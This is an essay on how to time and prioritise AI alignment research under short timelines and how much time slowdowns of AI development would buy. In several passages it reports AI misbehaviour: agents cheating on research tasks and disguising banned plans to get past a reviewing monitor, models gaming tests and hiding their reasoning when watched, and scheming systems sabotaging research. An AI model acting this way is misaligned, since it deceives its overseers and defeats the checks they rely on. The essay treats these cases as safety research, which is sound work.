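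An AI system doing alignment research could also work against the people who rely on it. Carlsmith considers systems that secretly seek power, which might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. People would then have to solve part of the alignment problem before they could trust AI to help with it.

He sees three ways around this. The earliest capable systems may not scheme, which he finds plausible if they resemble today's models. Developers might learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary measure, they could use systems they don't trust, but only under strong security and for work they can check thoroughly. He says this last option should scare us, and it suits experiments much better than conceptual research.

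Anthropic's agents have shown a mild form of the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, not counting any that the monitors missed. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan so that the system reviewing its proposals would approve it. The agents were trying to raise their scores rather than gain power, and none of these eight attempts reached the top three.

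### Could alignment benefit more than capabilities?

Optimists such as Carlsmith point out that capability research, like alignment research, involves vague goals and results that are hard to judge, so these difficulties will slow its automation too. Companies also want AI to do medical research and plan business strategy, which gives them a strong commercial reason to solve these difficulties. Carlsmith accepts that the solutions may arrive too late, because a company could automate capability research before the rest of science.

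Alignment experiments can also be small. Testing each method for reducing deception took only half an hour on a single chip, while improving a frontier model may require enormous training runs. If capability research spends more of its time waiting for computers, researchers who think faster will speed it up less. This could be the best reason to hope that alignment research will speed up more than capability research, but it depends on small experiments being informative about large models. Carlsmith notes that if the first and most expensive stage of training produces scheming, alignment researchers might have to repeat that stage many times.

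A third reply, from Wen and colleagues, is that agents may not need good judgement if they can try enough different ideas. They say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train AI on problems with no score. Trying many ideas works well when a test takes half an hour, but it is much less practical when each attempt takes six days and then needs an expert to read it. Wen and colleagues themselves expect that future methods may be hard to verify.

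When Anthropic introduced the August experiments, it described automation as increasingly important for safety research to keep pace. It's hard to tell whether safety research is keeping pace, because the available measurements mostly concern capabilities. They include METR's figure of 1.9 and OpenAI's statement in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page report on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

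The experiments with agents measure how quickly agents find a method, not how long it takes to show that the method works in a commercial model. To compare the two speed-ups, a company would have to time whole alignment projects with and without AI help, including the checking and the failed attempts.

Carlsmith is hopeful about automating alignment research but still wants developers to hold capabilities back while it happens. He thinks rushing through a huge amount of this research while AI was rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous, even if the AI researchers were good.

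## Which research should come first when time is short?

Until AI systems can do reliable alignment research, people have to decide which parts to do first. One rule is to start now on the work with the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, because nobody will be able to speed it up later. This makes sense only if the work can be finished before the deadline, and the longest chains that Soares imagines can't be finished in time if AI capabilities have seven or fewer doublings left. Another rule is to wait, because researchers learn more from models close to the dangerous ones, but this makes sense only if enough time will remain to do the work.

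### Early work and late work

In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when work on risks to human survival does the most good. His main reason to wait was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that other researchers would have done it anyway, or that policy mattered more. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

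Ord also gave reasons to work early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruits can bring in other recruits, so an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done one after another. Ord was least sure of this reason. The examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how that compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

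He therefore advised people to plan, train and recruit first, and to leave most direct research for later. That advice depended on a long wait. Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years, because in a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. When only two years remain, new recruits have little time to recruit others. Researchers can also better foresee which work will be useful, because the first dangerous models may closely resemble present ones. By Ord's reasoning, most of the direct work he wanted to postpone should be done now.

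Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to prepare for early deadlines even when they are unlikely. Many people will have the chance to prepare for a danger that comes late, but only the people working now can prepare for one that comes soon. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra year of work is then worth more where the total is small:

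value for soon / value for later = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each deadline, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total work done on the problem before the deadline. "Soon" meant within 20 years and "later" meant the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which made work for the early deadline 3.3 times as valuable as work for the late one. When he also assumed that early work attracts more work later, as Ord hoped, the result favoured the late deadline by about 1.5 to 1.

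The estimates varied so much that the exact results mean little. In the first version, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were of similar value and that early deadlines might deserve more attention. He suspected that people neglected early deadlines partly for fear of looking silly, since preparing for an unlikely event usually looks like a waste afterwards. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also recommends that funders spend more now.

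He used "soon" to mean any time up to 2035. Every date in the months-left table for a year-long horizon falls before then, so the case he treated as unlikely has become the main one.

### When the better choice changes

Suppose a team wants to learn how to detect a model that hides its plans, and has money for one nine-month attempt. If it starts now, its findings from present models have a 50 per cent chance of holding for the first dangerous ones. If it waits two doublings for a model more like those dangerous ones, the chance rises to 80 per cent. At the November rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the team would wait 7.2 months and finish after 16.2 months.

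| Doublings left | Months left | Chance of success if the team starts now | Chance of success if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 25.2 | 50% | 80% |

The team should choose a shorter project if one doubling is left, start now if three are left, and wait if seven are left. The same choices are best if each doubling takes seven months. If each takes 89 days and three are left, the team would finish about a week too late even if it started today.

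The team won't know how many doublings remain. If three and seven are equally likely, starting now has a 50 per cent chance of success and waiting has a 40 per cent chance. Waiting is better only if the team is more than 62.5 per cent sure that seven remain. Starting now is the better choice under uncertainty in this example because a team that starts too early may still get a useful answer, while one that waits too long gets none.

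AI help could reverse this. If better models let the team do the nine months of work in three, the team could wait 7.2 months and still finish at 10.2 months, just before the deadline in the middle row.

### The brink and the bacteria

Soares wrote a fictional dialogue, which he described as based on a true story, to argue against waiting. His opponent in it is a capabilities researcher who promises to pause just before AI becomes dangerous. The opponent argues that alignment is hard because nobody has an artificial mind to study, so building one will help. The opponent accepts that few years may remain by then, but expects far more researcher-years, since the best scientists will take an interest and companies will pay them to.

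Soares doubted that anyone would get much time at the brink. He expected several groups to make the same discoveries at once, and thought they would probably have published most of the important ideas before becoming secretive. He also expected their computer security to be poor, and excited people to convince themselves that it was safe to carry on. His main objection was that the researcher's plan assumed alignment needed little serial work, so that extra people could make up for lost years.

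The imaginary researcher was right that interest would grow, as the rise in safety papers since 2022 shows. But growing interest doesn't answer the objection about serial time. To answer it, the researcher would need to show that recent models shorten the remaining chain of sequential steps.

Amodei argues in his September 2026 essay that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares trying to fix their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can provide almost endless insight, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time as better operations (such as monitoring and secure test environments), alignment,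 interpretability, and testing.

The comparison works well for behaviour that weak models don't have, but less well for methods and mechanisms. François Jacob and Jacques Monod studied bacteria to work out how cells switch genes on and off, and the basic idea also applied to people. Amodei was criticising a pause rather than all early research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016.

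### Which findings needed recent models?

Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is the clearest case of a problem that researchers could not have studied much earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to zero, but rose to about 8 per cent when researchers suppressed that awareness.

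The remedy for this new problem already existed. At least a year earlier, researchers had changed a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations, making Claude 3 Sonnet talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. If they had waited for the problem to appear before developing the method, Anthropic would have had to delay the release assessment or rely on a meaningless score of zero.

Other findings did not require a recent model. Researchers demonstrated preference learning on simulated robots, found obfuscated arguments in experiments with human debaters, and produced superposition in tiny networks.

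Some opponents of a pause think early alignment research achieved little because, before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general AI system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one reader doubted that researchers needed larger models. Preference learning is the best counterexample to the claim that early research achieved little, because it came from this period and later helped make ChatGPT possible.

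But its history also shows that early research can miss how a method will fail. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. People could guess in 2017 that a model might exploit its reward, but they needed capable models to find out how it would do so and which remedies would fail. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case present methods fail completely.

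These cases suggest starting early on methods and on theory that applies to many kinds of model, and waiting to study a behaviour until a model shows it or can be trained to show it.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the need for serial time seriously and reduced its technical research. MIRI had worked on alignment since about 2003. It concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. Three years later, Soares said that programme had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and it explained the decision early in 2024.

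MIRI's main reason was that it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than those staff expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI placed its remaining hope in agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without such a suspension.

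This is a consistent response to Soares's argument. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years. Research that takes 25 years wouldn't finish in time even if it started first, so anyone who believes it is necessary has to delay AGI. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

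One colleague disagreed with the change. She thought research was still MIRI's greatest strength over the medium and long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading AI companies' leaders than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

A reader of the announcement thought MIRI had given up on theory too soon. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same background ideas. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because they couldn't give up the idea of absolute rest. The reader thought that someone with different ideas might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, since Newton, Darwin and Einstein had made great conceptual advances suddenly.

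The point that few people had tried is strong. The examples of sudden progress are weaker, because an advance can look sudden to outsiders after years of private work. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Newton began thinking about gravity in the 1660s and published his theory in 1687. Neither worked on the problem continuously, so the work could have taken less time, but these cases are poor evidence that such work is quick.

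Another reader worried that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress wasn't real. A defender replied that MIRI also relied on other arguments, but admitted to being much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time. The case for policy therefore depended on the same uncertain estimate of how long the research would take.

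### Google DeepMind's shorter projects

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks but kept doing technical research. The team found that partial understanding was already useful, while near-complete understanding still seemed a long way off. Rapid progress in AI had also given it new problems to study. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead".

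The team also regretted judging sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 by how accurately they reproduced activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any practical purpose. It learned more from practical tests.

Google DeepMind's researchers now start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a task on which they can measure success. Succeeding at the task must convince them that they are closer to solving the problem. They try simple methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where adjusting the activations worked better than more complex methods.

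One critic replied that the most important breakthroughs rarely begin with a plan for using them. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, let alone before he invented it. The critic thought that researchers who considered only work likely to be useful within ten years would avoid the deepest questions, and that much of the field seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk even if no one ever solved the whole problem. One of them added that scientists following their curiosity had helped create the danger.

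*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that pursuing measurable results gradually crowds out the attempt to understand. Its example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had.

Both objections are reasonable, and the team accepts that more ambitious research might work with enough time, but alignment researchers face a deadline that Newton did not. A ten-year limit on useful research is several times longer than the 25 months that seven doublings would take at the November rate, though it would sound short-sighted in most sciences. The risk of inventing an explanation is more serious, because it could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model. This risk is a reason to test the tools on models with known faults, which also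 suits short projects.

### One, three or seven doublings

The next table shows what each rule recommends for different deadlines. The shorter times use the November rate, and the longer ones use a doubling time of seven months.

| Doublings left | Months left | Start the longest chain now | Wait for more relevant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 7 | Finish work that is already close to a result | Stop waiting and study the present models |
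| 3 | 11 to 21 | Start the longest projects that can finish in time | Build tools and tests now, and save the main experiments for the next models |
| 7 | 25 to 49 | Start new methods that may need two to four years | Train people and build general tools before choosing specific projects |

The rules largely agree when one doubling is left, because no better model will arrive in time to study. They disagree most when seven doublings are left. Even then, a programme like debate, which took 69 months to work with frontier models, would finish too late if it progressed at the same speed. Sparse autoencoders took 36 months to inform a release decision, which would be fast enough only if doublings were slow.

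Cotton-Barratt's reason for concentrating on the earliest deadline is also weaker than it was in 2015. If only future work counted and the field stayed the same size, an extra month of work would be worth seven times as much with one doubling left as with seven left. But if researchers have already done the equivalent of five years of useful work at the field's present size, the extra month would be worth only 1.3 times as much.

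Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work among themselves than for what any one person does. The earlier example shows what would be lost by dividing the work. Suppose a funder pays for two teams that succeed or fail independently.

| The funder's choice | Chance that at least one team succeeds, with three doublings left | With seven doublings left |
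|---|---|---|
| Both teams start now | 75% | 75% |
| One starts and one waits | 50% | 90% |
| Both teams wait | 0 | 96% |

Splitting the teams does 25 percentage points worse than the best choice for that deadline if three doublings remain, and six points worse if seven remain. Splitting is the best choice overall for a funder who is between about 63 and 89 per cent sure that seven remain. A funder who is less sure does better to have both teams start, and one who is more sure does better to have both wait.

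Splitting looks better if similar teams make the same mistakes. If two teams that start now always succeed or fail together, having both start now gives only a 50 per cent chance of success, so the split does no worse with three doublings left. If two teams that wait also succeed or fail together, the split is better even with seven doublings left, with a 90 per cent chance of success compared with 80 per cent if both wait.

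The field now leans heavily away from theory. MIRI has cut back its theoretical work, Google DeepMind's team has moved to shorter projects, and very few safety papers deal with agent foundations. That leaves plenty of room for a new team working on theory, but work that takes ten years can help only if AI development slows a great deal.

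## How much research time would slower AI development buy?

The slowdowns that AI companies have adopted so far would probably give alignment researchers between a few days and a month. A longer wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, might give them up to five months. Completed steps in interpretability and debate research took from seven months to almost six years. Gaining that much time would require a deep and lasting cut in the computing power that companies use for AI research, or an international agreement to slow down.

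### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment. In November he added that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though he didn't say how long that would take. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely.

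In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the goal is to improve the odds of finishing alignment research in time or to make finishing in time likely. Suppose the remaining serial work is equally likely to take any length of time from one to 11 years, and AI becomes dangerous in 20 months. Researchers would have a 7 per cent chance of finishing in time. Two extra years would raise that to 27 per cent, about four times as high, but reaching 90 per cent would take more than eight extra years. So two years could help a great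 deal and still leave a large risk.

The two sides also seem to expect different kinds of work. A year or two makes the most sense if much of the remaining work consists of short tasks that many people can do at once. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for superintelligence.

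Allowing many years makes more sense if at least one missing piece of the research will take a long time. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, another AI Futures Project post, Westover (2026) says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Extra staff can do little to speed up the search for a missing concept like this.

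Two recent delays give each side some support. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This kind of work is easy to divide, and it went quickly.

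OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test GPT-6 Astra further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of that reasoning down. A few weeks was not enough time to learn how to test a model that recognises tests. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

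A year or two also looks short given Amodei's own forecast that interpretability would become reliable between April 2030 and April 2035. At the November rate, models would reach a year-long horizon in May 2028, 23 months before the earliest of those dates and almost seven years before the latest. If danger begins at a month-long horizon, the gaps are three and eight years. He made the forecast before AI agents could do much research, and developers might greatly reduce the risk without fully reliable interpretability. Still, a year or two would be enough for the interpretability research only if it went as fast as he hoped or AI sped it up.

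### Why six weeks may gain only three days

In November Amodei proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect on two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports that a 60–90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. If companies kept to a 14-day wait until AI reached these milestones, the first would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

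The six-week delay gains so little because the company's other research continues. Staff keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn. If the new model would have let them work 7 per cent faster, they would lose about three days' work by going without it for six weeks.

A waiting period before a company uses each new model also delays its research by less than the length of the wait, but the delays add up over successive models. Suppose each new model would double the speed of research. In a 14-day wait, the old model does work that the new one could have done in seven days, so the company loses a week per model, or four weeks after four models.

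These figures are medians from wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait relies on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use smaller improvements immediately.

Outsiders also can't check that Anthropic keeps its promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Even this critic believes Anthropic moved something, though, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

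The exemption could make the wait more useful than the modelled delays suggest. For 14 days, alignment researchers can use a new model that capability researchers can't. If the model doubled their speed, they would do four weeks' work in those two weeks, which is the kind of advantage that the race condition requires.

### Compared with the research histories

Four weeks is about an eighth of the seven months that researchers needed to get sparse autoencoders from a toy language model to a commercial one. The 60–90-day wait would cover less than half of that step, and less than a fifth of the 16 months between the commercial model and their first use in a release assessment. It would cover at most a tenth of the 30 months that debate took to go from working with frontier models to the first evidence that training with it reduces cheating.

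A short delay allows more research if the research is automated. In three days, an AI agent could run more than a hundred half-hour experiments like those in Anthropic's August study, one after another. If AI made all of alignment research ten times as fast, a five-month delay would allow as much research as 50 months at today's speed. It would allow much less if the important experiments took three months each.

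Longer waits before companies use new models would give researchers more time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They say this would delay when AI systems could sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves. Alignment researchers would therefore have longer to work with assistants less able to deceive them.

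### Slowing most of the research at once

Limiting computing power could gain much more time, because companies need it for experiments, training and running AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as depending on computing power and on algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need computing power. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The November doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. Models would reach a month-long horizon in about 15 months instead of seven, and a year-long horizon in 41 months instead of 20.

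That would gain about 20 months before the year-long horizon, close to the top of Amodei's range. But the model excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep accelerating progress through better software alone, which would make the gain smaller.

Westover suggests a much harsher stopgap that might cut computing power for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing. Simulations based on the AI Futures Project's model suggest that, after a tenfold cut, progress that would take one year with constant computing power would take about six years, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8.

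The slowdown is less than tenfold because a company with a tenth of the machines can still run its most promising experiments, and it keeps the models and methods it already has. However, it has to make up for its lack of machines with better software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The estimate of the slowdown could be too low, since it assumes the company never needs to train a new model from scratch.

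### Would rivals catch up?

A common objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that have already worked. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

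There is fairly little evidence for these numbers. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead. It based this estimate on little evidence, and American companies have since made distillation harder.

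Even if Chinese companies didn't slow down, the 60–90-day wait would shorten the US lead of six or seven months by 3.5 to five months. A lead of 13 or 14 months would not cover even two years of slowdown. Lifland therefore thinks slowing down for many years would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the US to seek coordination with China, but Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a slowdown within the US could be enough.

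Companies in the same country face a similar problem. Rodriguez says none of them wants to slow down first, because its rivals could take its customers, investors and best researchers. If the leading company were two months ahead and stopped for six, the world would gain only two months, because the second company would overtake it.

### Would progress jump afterwards?

Factories would keep making chips during a pause, so companies might resume with far more computing power and make up the lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly reverses or evades it, and if progress can return to roughly where it would have been. Lifting the restriction slowly would avoid the first condition.

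If AI development partly catches up after a pause, some research could gain time while other research loses it. Suppose AI would become dangerous in 20 months, but companies pause for 12 months and then work faster, reaching that point 14 months after they resume. Theorists would have 26 months instead of 20. But researchers who need nearly dangerous models would have them for only three and a half months, instead of the five they would have had without the pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may not lengthen that period and may even shorten it. It favors limits that people can tighten or relax as they learn more.

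Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, but is more open to adjusting the speed. Others think it is risky to save the slowdown for later. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and waiting until the edge to brake, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down when it matters most. He thinks an AI takeover is about as likely as not if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

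Some critics have the opposite worry, that AI development might never recover. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would scare off investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. The author thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This objection is about the benefits people would lose, and an AI winter would still give alignment researchers more time, although some would lose their jobs because AI companies pay for much of their work. Progress can't both jump after a pause and fail to restart, so the two objections can't both be decisive.

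### Will anyone agree to it in time?

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

American voters are more favourable. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if those rules slow development. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about eight months after models would reach a year-long horizon at the November rate.

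*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about regulation but doesn't rule out an extraordinary effort by governments, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Frontier AI also depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which would help governments enforce a slowdown.

### What would the time be for?

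Amodei's question about a pause in 2023, what people would do with the extra time, still applies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility and has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well. He concludes that people need more time, but without a plan it is hard to say how much.

One answer is to slow down until researchers reach a goal, rather than for a fixed period. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. This avoids guessing how long the serial work will take. But if the milestone depends on an idea no one has had yet, the limits could last for decades, and companies would face pressure to declare success early.

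Extra time is useful even without a detailed plan, because everyone in the field gets it. A month's delay gives 620 safety researchers about 52 researcher-years of work. Funders could buy that much labour by hiring, but they couldn't buy the extra month. Even if all the work could be divided among more people, someone who gave the field 14 extra hours a year would contribute as much as one average researcher working full time.

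The AI Futures Project discusses three larger plans, which would gain very different amounts of time. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe Plan A as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Plan A would include a pause of a couple of years, agreed between the US and China. Plan S is an international ban on building more powerful AI until people know how to do it safely. Under Plan B, which assumes no agreement, the US would slow down as much as its lead allowed and try to extend that lead by holding China back.

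| Time gained | Slowdown | Research that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Days to about 4 weeks | Anthropic's six-week delay or 14-day wait | Security fixes and short automated experiments |
| 3.5 to 5 months | A 60–90-day wait for all leading companies | One more three-month round of experiments |
| Up to about 14 months, or more if the US slows China | Plan B | Moving a method from a toy model to a commercial one |
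| About 10 years | Plan A | A programme as long as debate's first 69 months |
| No fixed limit | Plan S | Even Soares's 25-year pieces |

Semafor objects that Plan A depends on brave world leaders, and that they are scarcer than computer chips. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate Plan A or S. He would fall back on Plan B only if China seemed determined to race whatever the US offered.

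Researchers have to choose projects before they know which of these will happen. Mowshowitz says a plan should not assume that the crucial events come after 2027, and should not fail if they do. A ten-year research programme that produced nothing useful until its last year would depend on those events coming after 2027, and only Plan A or Plan S would give it time to finish.
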